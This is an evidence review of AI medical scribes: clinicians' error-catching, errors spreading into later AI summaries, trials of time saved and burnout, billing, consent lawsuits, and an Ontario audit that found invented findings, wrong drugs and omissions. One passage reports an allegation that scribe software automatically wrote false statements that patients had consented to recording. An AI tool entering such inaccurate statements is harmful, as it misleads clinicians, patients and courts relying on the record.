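Scribes may also weaken the memory that clinicians need to notice omissions in a note. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, so AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall less about their patients. None of the scribe studies covered here tested this. If it is true, the clinicians who get the most help from a scribe would be the least able to notice what it left out.

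The best available experiment is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they did about equally well on omissions and objective errors. AI checkers, by contrast, were much worse at detecting omissions.

However, omissions could be harder to catch in visit notes than in messages. A physician answering a written question can reread it to check whether the draft covers everything. When a clinician reviews a scribe's note, the conversation is over, and they may not have time to open the transcript. This is a guess until somebody tests it.

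No published experiment appears to have planted errors in a scribe's notes and counted how many clinicians caught. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes skills that trainee doctors need to use scribes, argues that clinician review works only if the reviewer is competent and the review takes place. It finds that the published evidence does not establish either condition.

The missing number matters a great deal. If the UC Davis physicians had caught serious errors only as often as the physicians in the message study caught planted ones, they would have signed between 270 and 300 of the roughly 400 drafts with a serious error still in place, instead of the 60 in the earlier calculation. This is not a forecast, since physicians may catch errors much more often when they have just seen the patient, but nothing published so far rules it out.

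The experiment would not be hard to run. Clinicians could see actors playing patients, do other work for a few hours, and then review draft notes in which researchers had changed some facts and removed others. Because the researchers would know every planted error, they could measure how many went uncorrected and whether omissions went uncorrected more often than changed facts.

### How long editing takes

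Few studies have measured how long clinicians spend correcting a draft. O'Kane and colleagues report an average of 4.5 minutes per note, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a clinician who saw 20 patients. However, the visits were simulated and the time varied between products. There appears to be no comparable measurement from real visits.

Clinicians in a simulation have no patients waiting and may take more care than usual, so editing notes from real visits could be faster. That is a real saving if the drafts are good, but if clinicians are skimming, they are skipping part of the safety check. Studies that measure only the total time clinicians spend on notes cannot show which is happening.

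AI scribes also create work unrelated to errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison of products in which clinicians needed four to seven steps to sign in and start the scribe, and most products required them to copy the draft into the record by hand. Long drafts also take longer to read. One Irvine clinician called them "too wordy and paragraphy", and others spent time deleting repetition. In the notes Cho and colleagues studied, final versions contained 28% fewer everyday health terms and 29% fewer clinical terms than drafts, which suggests that clinicians cut a good deal of text.

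### What happens to an error after signing

Once a clinician signs a note, other people and software rely on it. Sorin and Klang describe how an error could spread. A later doctor might copy a wrong dose into the next medication list, or a referral letter might repeat it. If the note leaves out the patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Copying and pasting spread errors in this way before AI scribes existed. Sorin and Klang present no data on how often scribe errors spread, and they call for studies that follow errors from the visit through to later notes, orders and referrals.

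Errors could spread when AI software reads an earlier mistake and repeats it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) simulated this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using the records of 300 hospital patients from a database that predates AI-written notes. For each test, one AI model reworded a passage in the record, then made a second version that also mentioned a possible diagnosis the record did not support. Another model summarized the hospital stay from each version of the record. The researchers counted the diagnosis as having spread if it appeared only in the summary based on the second version.

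With the main model tested, the planted diagnosis spread in 24.6% of cases when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related conditions and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. When a different model wrote the planted text, and wrote less of it, the main model's rates fell to 10.2% for related conditions and 8.3% for unrelated ones.

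Most of the planted diagnoses did not spread, and those that did almost always remained possibilities in the summary. That is better than stating them as facts, but a possibility can still lead to tests. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those had spread, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The researchers chose the pairs to cover different kinds of cases, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur.

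This result also applies to the cautious wording that clinicians add to drafts. Changing "has" to "possibly has" makes a note more accurate if the diagnosis is uncertain, but it does not stop the diagnosis from reappearing in later summaries. A clinician who thinks the scribe invented a condition should therefore delete it rather than soften the wording.

The standard quality scores for the summaries barely changed when a planted diagnosis spread, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

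Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when AI-written summaries accumulate in a record. When these summaries made up half of the text, the main model's own summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the added text was snippets copied from human notes. This modest loss was about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs of the model. Having an AI model reword human notes without changing their content caused no measurable loss, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

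The simulation used hospital records rather than scribe notes, and it followed each error through only one further summary. In practice, several clinicians and programs may read the same note over many years. Some will repeat an error, and others may correct it.

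## Trials of time saved, workload and burnout

An AI scribe saves time only if reviewing its draft takes the clinician less time than writing the note would have. In most studies reviewing is faster, typically by about a minute for each visit in which the clinician uses the scribe. Burnout appears to improve more than such a small saving would suggest, although many of the surveys supporting this are weak.

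### Two randomized trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA Health to use DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual for two months. With Nabla, time spent writing each note fell by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

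UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind these percentages. Physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. But the control group also got 18 seconds faster without a scribe, so Nabla accounted for only about 23 of the 41 seconds.

The trial is weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, compares the two products directly and puts Nabla ahead by 7.8%, with a confidence interval of 0.1% to 15.5%.

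The trial averaged time over all notes, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla did not change the time spent on other notes, a 23-second average saving works out to about 78 seconds for each visit in which physicians used it.

With either product, burnout scores improved by nearly three points on a 10-to-50 scale compared with the control group. Physicians also reported a lower workload, though with Nabla that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Lukac and colleagues treat these findings as provisional because time was the trial's main outcome.

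Physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild adverse event. It could easily have missed rare or delayed harm, because physicians used the scribes for only two months and no one independently checked the notes.

The second trial tested Abridge with 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. Every participant eventually received the scribe, but the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups that started at different times, so they could compare clinicians who had started with those still waiting.

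Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing two main outcomes.

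Work outside normal hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but this result depended on a few extreme values. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction was 0.19 hours and no longer significant. Afshar and Baumann trace the extreme values to converting each clinician's time to a standard eight-hour day. Such a conversion counts one hour of evening work after a two-hour clinic as four hours.

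Both trials relied on willing clinicians. UCLA recruited through department emails and referrals from leaders, and UW Health required participants to be willing to use the scribe. Random assignment makes the comparison within each trial fair, but the results do not show what would happen if a hospital required reluctant clinicians to use a scribe.

### About a minute per visit

A much larger, nonrandomized study compared clinicians at five US academic health systems. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that 1,809 of the 8,581 clinicians received access to a scribe. After adjustment, they spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than colleagues without access, and their total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes.

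For a clinician who sees 20 patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes works out to 48 seconds a visit. The clinicians in the study averaged about 20 visits a week, so many may have seen fewer patients per eight hours and saved more time on each. The saving was still small compared with the time they spent in the record. NEJM Clinician reports that primary care clinicians spent about an hour in the record for every hour of care before they had a scribe, and that adoption cut total record time by about two minutes per hour of care.

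Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their notes saved more time, 27.3 minutes per eight hours. Their visits may have suited it best, so others might not save as much by using it more often. Doctors in training saved 94.4 minutes, a result so far from the others that it needs confirmation.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a smaller study in Singapore, used observers to time nine experienced scribe users and counted the time they spent reviewing, editing and copying drafts into the record. This makes it the most direct test of whether reviewing takes less time than writing. Computer logs can miss some of that work if clinicians edit drafts in the vendor's web portal, as they did at Akron.

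*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, by Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, examined 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. Physicians chose when to use the scribe. They used it in 18.2% of visits, more often with younger and less seriously ill patients. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but physicians may also have favored visits that were easy to document for reasons the data did not capture.

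In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months and compared the heaviest users' times with their own earlier times. Akron's pilot made a similar comparison and found a saving of 2.8 minutes per appointment, according to a systematic review by Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*.

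| Setting | Compared with | Time saved on notes, per visit |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Physicians randomly assigned to no scribe | 23 seconds, averaged over all notes |
| UCLA, DAX | Physicians randomly assigned to no scribe | No significant saving |
| UW Health | Clinicians randomly assigned to start later | About 65 seconds, assuming 20 visits in eight hours |
| Five health systems | Colleagues without access | 48 seconds, assuming 20 visits in eight hours |
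| Singapore | The same clinicians in another session | 48 seconds |
| Stanford emergency department | Visits without the scribe | 73 seconds during the shift |
| Hawaii, heavy users | The same clinicians before the pilot | 91 seconds |
| Akron | The same clinicians before the pilot | 168 seconds |

The two largest savings, in Hawaii and Akron, come from before-and-after studies. At UCLA, the control group's improvement was nearly as large as Nabla's effect, so some of the time saved in Hawaii and Akron may not have come from the scribe. The Hawaii figure also covers only heavy users.

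Simulations are an even poorer guide to savings in practice. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that primary care clinicians cut their documentation time by 69.1% in simulated visits. The reduction in the five health systems was about 10%. Part of the gap must arise because many clinicians with access to a scribe leave it off for most visits.

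Individual experience also varies. In an earlier pilot, described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one clinician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

There is little evidence that scribes reduce clinicians' after-hours work. The five-system study found no significant change, and neither did *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which compared 125 users at the University of Chicago with 478 similar non-users. In Stanford's emergency department, documentation time after the shift rose by nine seconds per visit.

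Clinicians' impressions differ greatly from the logged times. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians who reported working at least eight hours a week after hours fell from 25 to 6. In the logs, heavy users' after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The survey covered all 79 clinicians and the logs only the 45 heavy users, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

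### Burnout surveys

Surveys taken before and after clinicians adopt a scribe often show large drops in burnout. For *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days with the Abridge scribe. Among the 186 in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Boston, reports in *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine* that the share there fell by 21.2 percentage points after 84 days.

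Neither study had a control group. Clinicians may volunteer for a scribe when they feel most overwhelmed, and some would have felt better a month or two later even without one. If a scribe was introduced just before a quieter season, any improvement due to the season would also look like an effect of the scribe.

Volunteers may also want the product to succeed. The survey by Olson and colleagues was not anonymous, and Abridge sent it at five of the six health systems. An Abridge employee was a coauthor, though independent researchers did the analysis. The follow-up questions began with "With Abridge", which could have led clinicians to rate the product rather than describe how they felt.

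Many clinicians did not respond to the surveys. Of the 451 who joined the study by Olson and colleagues, 272 completed both surveys. In the study of Mass General Brigham and Emory, only 22% of Mass General Brigham's 873 users, or about 190 people, answered at 84 days, and the response rate at Emory was 11%. If burnout fell by 21.2 points among the Mass General Brigham respondents and did not change among the other users there, the average fall across all 873 would be less than five points. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how the others felt, but the researchers think their respondents were probably the more enthusiastic users.

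The Hawaii pilot largely avoided this problem because all 79 clinicians who finished it answered both surveys. The number with burnout fell from 47 to 40, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies, including the two large surveys, and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half. However, they estimated that the odds ratio in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 3.82, meaning that scribes could nearly eliminate burnout or greatly increase it. They rated the evidence that scribes reduce burnout as low-certainty.

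The surveys may be right about clinicians who want a scribe. At UW Health, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. That is also a simple before-and-after count, but the trial's randomized comparison supports a real improvement, and clinicians returned 99.7% of its surveys. Scribes seem to make willing clinicians feel less exhausted, but the size of the benefit for everyone else is unknown.

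### Why burnout falls more than time

Rebecca Mishuris was the senior author of the five-system study and a senior author of the earlier Mass General Brigham survey. When the survey came out, she said physicians reported having "their nights and weekends back". The five-system study found no significant change in after-hours work. Mishuris said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

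One possible explanation, which Olson and colleagues raise, is that small changes have an outsized influence. Saving ten minutes, for example, may let a parent get home for dinner. But the UCLA trial suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation, because DAX saved no measurable time there, yet its users' burnout scores improved at least as much as those of Nabla's users.

A scribe may instead make the work less tiring. Without one, clinicians have to remember each conversation until they have time to write it up, often while listening to the next patient. In Hawaii, clinicians' ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort fell by 44% to 58%, far more than their time on notes did. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe relieves mental load even when it saves little time. Ten UW Health clinicians interviewed after the trial also described less stress and more attention for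 the patient. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away.

Expectations could produce the same pattern, because clinicians in both randomized trials knew whether they had a scribe. Those who had one may have reported feeling better because they expected to, and those without one may have been disappointed. The DAX result fits this explanation as well as it fits reduced mental effort. At UW Health, the effect on exhaustion did not noticeably change during the 24-week trial, which is some evidence that it was not just brief enthusiasm.

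A trial could separate time from the other explanations by giving one group a scribe and another group as many free minutes each day as the scribe saves. If the scribe group felt much better than the other group, the saved time alone could not explain the difference. Expectations would be harder to rule out, because clinicians know whether they are using a scribe. Researchers could at least track outcomes that do not depend on a questionnaire, such as how many clinicians resign or reduce their hours.

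### More visits and higher bills

Hospitals may hope that clinicians will use the time they save to see more patients. In the five health systems, clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 more visits a week. The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, roughly what vendors can charge for a scribe. The University of Chicago study found no change in the number of visits.

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) separately studied UCSF, one of the five systems. Physicians who adopted a scribe had 0.80 more visits a week than those who did not. They also billed 1.81 more relative value units, which Medicare uses to set how much it pays for a service. That came to about $3,044 a year per physician.

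A working paper by economists, *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), reports a far larger gain. It followed 1,868 physicians in a large hospital network that gave them access to Abridge at different times. The economists estimate that access raised productivity by about 20%, measured in work relative value units, which reflect the physician's own work. Physicians saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at the two highest levels of complexity. They did not know exactly when they would get access, which makes the comparison more credible than one between volunteers and everyone else.

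The paper's figures are not quite consistent, however. It reports a gain of about 35 units a month over an earlier average of 226.8, which is 15%, not 20%. The extra visits don't fully explain the gain either. If physicians billed six extra visits at 2.80 units each, the paper's value for a long and complex visit, they would add about 17 units. Moving three other visits from 1.30 units to 2.80 would add fewer than five. The other 13 or so units must come from something else, such as procedures, or from an error in one of the estimates. At UCSF the whole gain was only about eight units a month.

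It is also unclear how much of the added billing reflects added care. More complete notes could let physicians charge properly for work they had underbilled. They could also lead to upcoding, or billing for more complex care than the patient received. Aslim and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect care that physicians delivered, but they did not compare the bills with what happened in the visits. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in the share of claims that insurers rejected, and they leave the question open.

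The UW Health trial gives some support to the more favorable view. Professional coders reviewed 6,110 notes and scored how well the documentation supported the diagnosis on the bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for those written without it. The bills matched the scribe notes better, but an error in a note could make both the note and the bill wrong.

Some of the clearest financial savings have come from replacing human scribes. After the trial, UW Health expanded the AI scribe to 556 clinicians and cut the number who used remote human scribes from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann report that this lowered costs by $4.4 million.

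The Medical Republic reports that Kaiser Permanente researchers, in a commentary on the five-system study, warn against using extra visits to justify the cost of scribes. If hospitals use all the saved time for more appointments, clinicians and patients may lose the benefit.

### Whether clinicians spend the time on checking

Some of the saved time seems to go to other work in the record. In the five health systems, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes but total record time fell by 13.4, so clinicians spent about two and a half more minutes on other tasks. The researchers suggest these might include reviewing documentation for accuracy, answering patients' messages and following up test results, but they did not measure time spent on each. In Singapore, eye contact rose but the total time per patient did not change significantly.

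No study in the table separately reported how long clinicians spent checking drafts. Gong and colleagues call this work "verification burden" and found that none of the 21 studies in their review had measured it with a validated questionnaire. Huang and colleagues observed that Toronto physicians spent "nontrivial time" preparing drafts for the record, but gave no figure.

This matters because the saving is small. If a clinician saves 48 seconds a visit, spending 48 more seconds checking each note would cancel it. Physicians in the message experiment missed most of the planted errors, so a hospital may well want its clinicians to check more carefully. That could use up much of the time saved. It could perhaps also undo some of the relief, if clinicians feel less tired partly because they think less about the note.

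In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, physicians left 80% to 90% of the scribe's text unchanged, and the share rose as they gained experience with it. That figure covers only the drafts they kept, which came from 29% of recorded sessions. Aslim and colleagues see the rise as a sign of growing skill and collaboration, but lighter editing can also mean that physicians are checking less.

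None of these studies compared signed notes with recordings of the visits. UCLA asked physicians how often they noticed mistakes. In Hawaii, clinicians rated 494 of their own notes and gave 86.6% of them a good score for accuracy. UW Health had a language model score 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but AI checkers are poor at detecting omissions. The five-system study did not assess note quality (ReachMD, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions*, 2026).

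A future randomized trial could record a sample of visits in both groups, with patients' permission, and have reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings. The control group would provide a baseline error rate, because clinicians also make mistakes in notes they write themselves. If the scribe group finished sooner with no more errors than the control group, scribes would have saved time without making the notes less accurate. More errors would mean that clinicians saved some of that time by skipping checks.

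## Lawsuits, court rulings and public audits

Between November 2025 and November 2026, patients brought at least four lawsuits accusing US health systems of recording medical visits without proper consent. All four concern the Abridge scribe, and no court appears to have decided whether the accusations are true. An audit in Ontario describes problems with how a government agency chose scribes, and reporting on therapists in California describes problems with what clinicians know about them.

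Cases like these cannot show how often safeguards fail. Patients who never read their notes may not find out they were recorded, and lawyers and journalists look for striking examples. The four lawsuits also don't show that Abridge is worse than other scribes, because many large health systems use it and asking for permission is the clinic's job.

### Who has to agree to a recording

US federal law allows a recording if one person in the conversation consents, and the clinician who starts the scribe can be that person. All-party consent laws forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. Under California's all-party law, both the patient and the clinician must generally agree before a scribe starts recording, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Pennsylvania and Washington also have all-party laws, while Ohio requires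 only one person's consent.

Under an exception to the federal rule, one person's consent does not protect someone who records a conversation in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy. Patients who sue a hospital under federal law will probably need to rely on this exception if their clinician agreed to the recording.

### What a hospital may share with a vendor

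HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, governs what happens to the information afterward. Under HIPAA, a scribe vendor is a "business associate", a company that handles patient information on a hospital's behalf. The hospital needs a contract with the vendor, and HIPAA's rules also bind the vendor directly. Once the contract is in place, HIPAA generally allows the hospital to send the vendor a recording to produce a note without asking the patient for separate permission.

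A hospital can therefore comply with HIPAA and still break a state recording law. When a hospital answers a complaint about secret recording by saying its scribe is HIPAA-compliant, it has not addressed whether the patient agreed to be recorded. Patients also cannot sue under HIPAA, which helps explain why their lawyers rely so heavily on state law.

It is harder to say whether a vendor may use recordings to improve its product. The contract may allow the vendor to de-identify patient information, and HIPAA doesn't cover de-identified information. But HIPAA counts voice prints as identifying details, so recordings would be harder to de-identify than transcripts.

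### When a vendor counts as a third party

A patient might know that the doctor is using a note-taking tool but not that a company will receive the conversation. That patient could argue that the company was an outsider listening in. The hospital could reply that the vendor's software was just part of the hospital's equipment.

Federal judges in California have accepted both kinds of argument in cases about websites. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge compared a vendor that captured visitors' activity for its client to a tape recorder in the client's hands. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge decided that a vendor that could use the data for its own purposes could be a third party even if it never did. By the second standard, a scribe company that can use recordings to improve its product is much more exposed to legal claims than one that can only write the note, so secondary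 use could affect whether the recording itself was legal.

The patient suing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego argues more broadly that capturing the audio and sending it outside the organization is enough for liability, even if no human at the vendor listens, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*. If courts agreed, a hospital in California would need patients' consent to the vendor's involvement as well as to being recorded.

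Two recent rulings in related cases favored the defendants. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed claims that a dental company and its phone provider had used AI to record and analyze patients' calls without consent, according to the blog post *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office* (2026). In October 2026, Washington's highest court ruled that the state's privacy act did not bar Seattle Children's Hospital from using a Meta tracking tool on its public website (Law360's *Wash. Justices Say Privacy Act Doesn't Bar Hospital Pixel Use*). Neither case involved recording in an examination room, where patients have a much stronger claim to privacy than on a public website.

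The same issue arises outside medicine. The lawyer Ruehr describes claims that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants' knowledge (*10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*).

### Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in a San Diego state court in late November 2025. De Marco (2025) reports his allegations in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Saucedo says he visited a Sharp clinic in July 2025 and didn't learn that it had recorded him until he read his medical notes. He says when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

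The most serious allegation is that chart notes stated that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented" when they had not. Both de Marco and Fisher Phillips describe this part of the complaint.

Accounts of the complaint differ on how those words got into the notes. De Marco reports a claim that Abridge inserted them automatically, while Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports that the clinic is accused of marking patients as consenting instead of asking them. A staff member who writes a false statement misreports one visit, but if software adds the same sentence to every note, it will be wrong whenever a clinician forgets to ask, and it won't show that the clinician asked even when they did.

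The audio also might not show whether the patient consented. If a clinician correctly asks for permission before starting the scribe, as those in the English pilot did, the recording may not include the request. Asking the patient to confirm once the recording has started would provide better evidence and take a few seconds.

Saucedo also faults Sharp for not using safeguards such as notices before the visit or a visible or audible sign of recording. His lawyers argue that California's medical privacy law required written authorization before Sharp shared identifiable information with an outside company. The law has an exception for companies that process medical data for a health care provider, so Sharp may argue that it needed no separate authorization for Abridge.

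Saucedo seeks $5,000 per violation, according to *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office*, and his lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. This is a rough upper estimate, and a likely award would be smaller because patients who agreed to the recording would not have the same claim.

Sharp said patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax, so it has not publicly explained how its clinicians asked for permission. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

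That month, three patients filed a similar federal lawsuit against two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. They allege violations of the federal wiretap law and California's recording and medical privacy laws, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026). Sutter said it evaluates its technology carefully and follows the law, and MemorialCare declined to comment (Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*).

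EMARKETER points out that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for requesting consent. If the patients' accounts are accurate, the clinics had suitable wording available but lacked a way to make sure that clinicians used it.

### Allegheny Health Network and Highmark

A newer case tests the same theory in Pennsylvania. In November 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a recently filed class action over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network, a Pittsburgh-area hospital system. The lawsuit also involves the network's parent company, Highmark Health, which owns a large health insurer.

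The central allegation is that using AI to record visits violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. That law generally requires everyone's consent, so the clinician's alone would not be enough. Neither organization appears to have responded publicly in detail, and no court has ruled on the claim. The case is too new to show much beyond the spread of these lawsuits from California to other states that require everyone's consent.

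### Dayton Children's Hospital

In late November 2026, Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported on a federal lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The dispute is mainly about what happened to recordings after they were made. The plaintiffs allege that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this.

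The parent who first brought the case also claims that nobody mentioned the scribe. That parent's two children received care at the hospital, including mental health services. The hospital could disprove this claim without disproving the other, because a parent might have agreed to a scribe without hearing anything about product improvement.

Ohio's one-party consent rule may make the recording itself hard to challenge, since a clinician can supply the necessary consent. That could explain the focus on secondary use of the recordings, though the lack of patient consent is still part of the case. The outcome may depend largely on what the hospital's contract with Abridge allowed and whether the company removed identifying details before using the recordings.

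The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations and uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. The law described above suggests that HIPAA compliance alone would not show that parents knew how Abridge used the recordings.

The scale of recording at Dayton is also unclear. The plaintiffs say the hospital had adopted Abridge across all its clinics by May 2025, but a local television station reported around that time that about 25% of the hospital's providers used it. Both could be true if every clinic had the tool but most clinicians didn't use it. Van Alstin describes the case as already having class-action status, which would be unusually early. That status would allow one case to represent many patients, but it would not mean the allegations are true.

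### A patient's request for the recording

In the Washington case, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, Gail Renee Raphael asked a court for an injunction to obtain the audio of her March 2026 telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. The clinic had recorded the visit with Microsoft's DAX, an AI scribe.

The judge ruled against her in one of the first decisions of its kind in the country. According to the AMA, the judge agreed with the clinic that the audio served administrative purposes, and compared it to a doctor's handwritten notes, which help the doctor write the medical record but are not part of it. By this reasoning, patients have a right to see the signed note but not the material used to write it.

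A recording is more like a doctor's handwritten notes in its purpose than in its contents. The notes contain only what the doctor chose to write down, as the doctor interpreted it, while the recording contains the patient's own words, including anything the doctor misheard or the scribe left out.

HIPAA lets patients ask for corrections to their medical records, but a provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement, but the disputed text stays in place. If a note says that a patient denied chest pain and the patient remembers reporting it, a later reader cannot tell who is right. The audio could settle the question, but under the Washington ruling the patient cannot insist on hearing it.

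Patients are no worse off in this respect than when doctors took notes by hand. But a clinic may now hold a recording that could resolve the dispute, until someone deletes it. At Sharp, the audio reportedly stayed on the vendor's servers for about a month, so a patient would have had to read the note and object within that time. In Washington, patients who want to make their own recording need the doctor's agreement, because state law requires all parties to consent.

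Privacy is another argument for the judge's approach. If recordings were part of the medical record, hospitals might have to keep them for years, giving hackers and others more time to get hold of them. Patients who want an accurate note may therefore want different rules from patients who want as little stored as possible.

The ruling does not bind courts in other states, and it concerned only a patient's request for access. A patient who sues over an injury might obtain a recording as evidence, if it still exists.

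### Ontario's audit of 20 scribes

The Canadian evidence is stronger than the evidence from the US lawsuits because it consists of findings rather than allegations. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health care providers could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency had chosen them.

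Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes, which medical professionals compared with the conversations. All 20 approved vendors submitted notes with at least one kind of inaccuracy.

- **Invented information:** Nine of the 20 scribes made something up. Examples included a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests, and a statement that the clinician had found no masses, none of which anyone had mentioned.
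- **Wrong drug:** Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- **Missing information:** Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Six did so in both.

These percentages are shares of vendors, so they do not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Every vendor received the same two recordings. A single drug name that was hard to hear could have caused errors by many scribes, and a different pair of recordings might have produced quite different numbers.

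The test may also have made the scribes look better than they were. Supply Ontario did not ask for live demonstrations, so a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best note, or edited a note before submitting it. Vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, and the auditors did not report that any had cheated. The notes still contained errors, even though vendors had a strong incentive to submit accurate ones.

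Supply Ontario knew about the inaccuracies, but accuracy counted for little in its scoring, as a selection of the criteria shows.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Independent security report | 20 | 4% | 7 |
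| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |

A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth nearly eight times as many points as the accuracy of its notes. Vendors needed 371 of 530 points to be approved at this stage. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still have earned up to 510 points.

The agency also relied heavily on vendors' own statements. Eleven of the 20 vendors did not submit independent security reports or certificates, and five did not submit assessments of threats and privacy risks. Supply Ontario accepted vendors' word that they kept data in Canada. It asked them to describe how they controlled bias, such as errors with unfamiliar accents, but did not require test results.

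In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Ontario doctors who use scribes argue that this reliance on vendors matters more than the hallucinations that made headlines. They have a point, because a doctor can correct a wrong drug in a draft but has no practical way to check where a vendor stores its data.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with doctors (Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is correct, and the test did not show that any patient was harmed. But such tests are meant to find problems before doctors use the product, and Supply Ontario approved all 20 vendors despite the errors.

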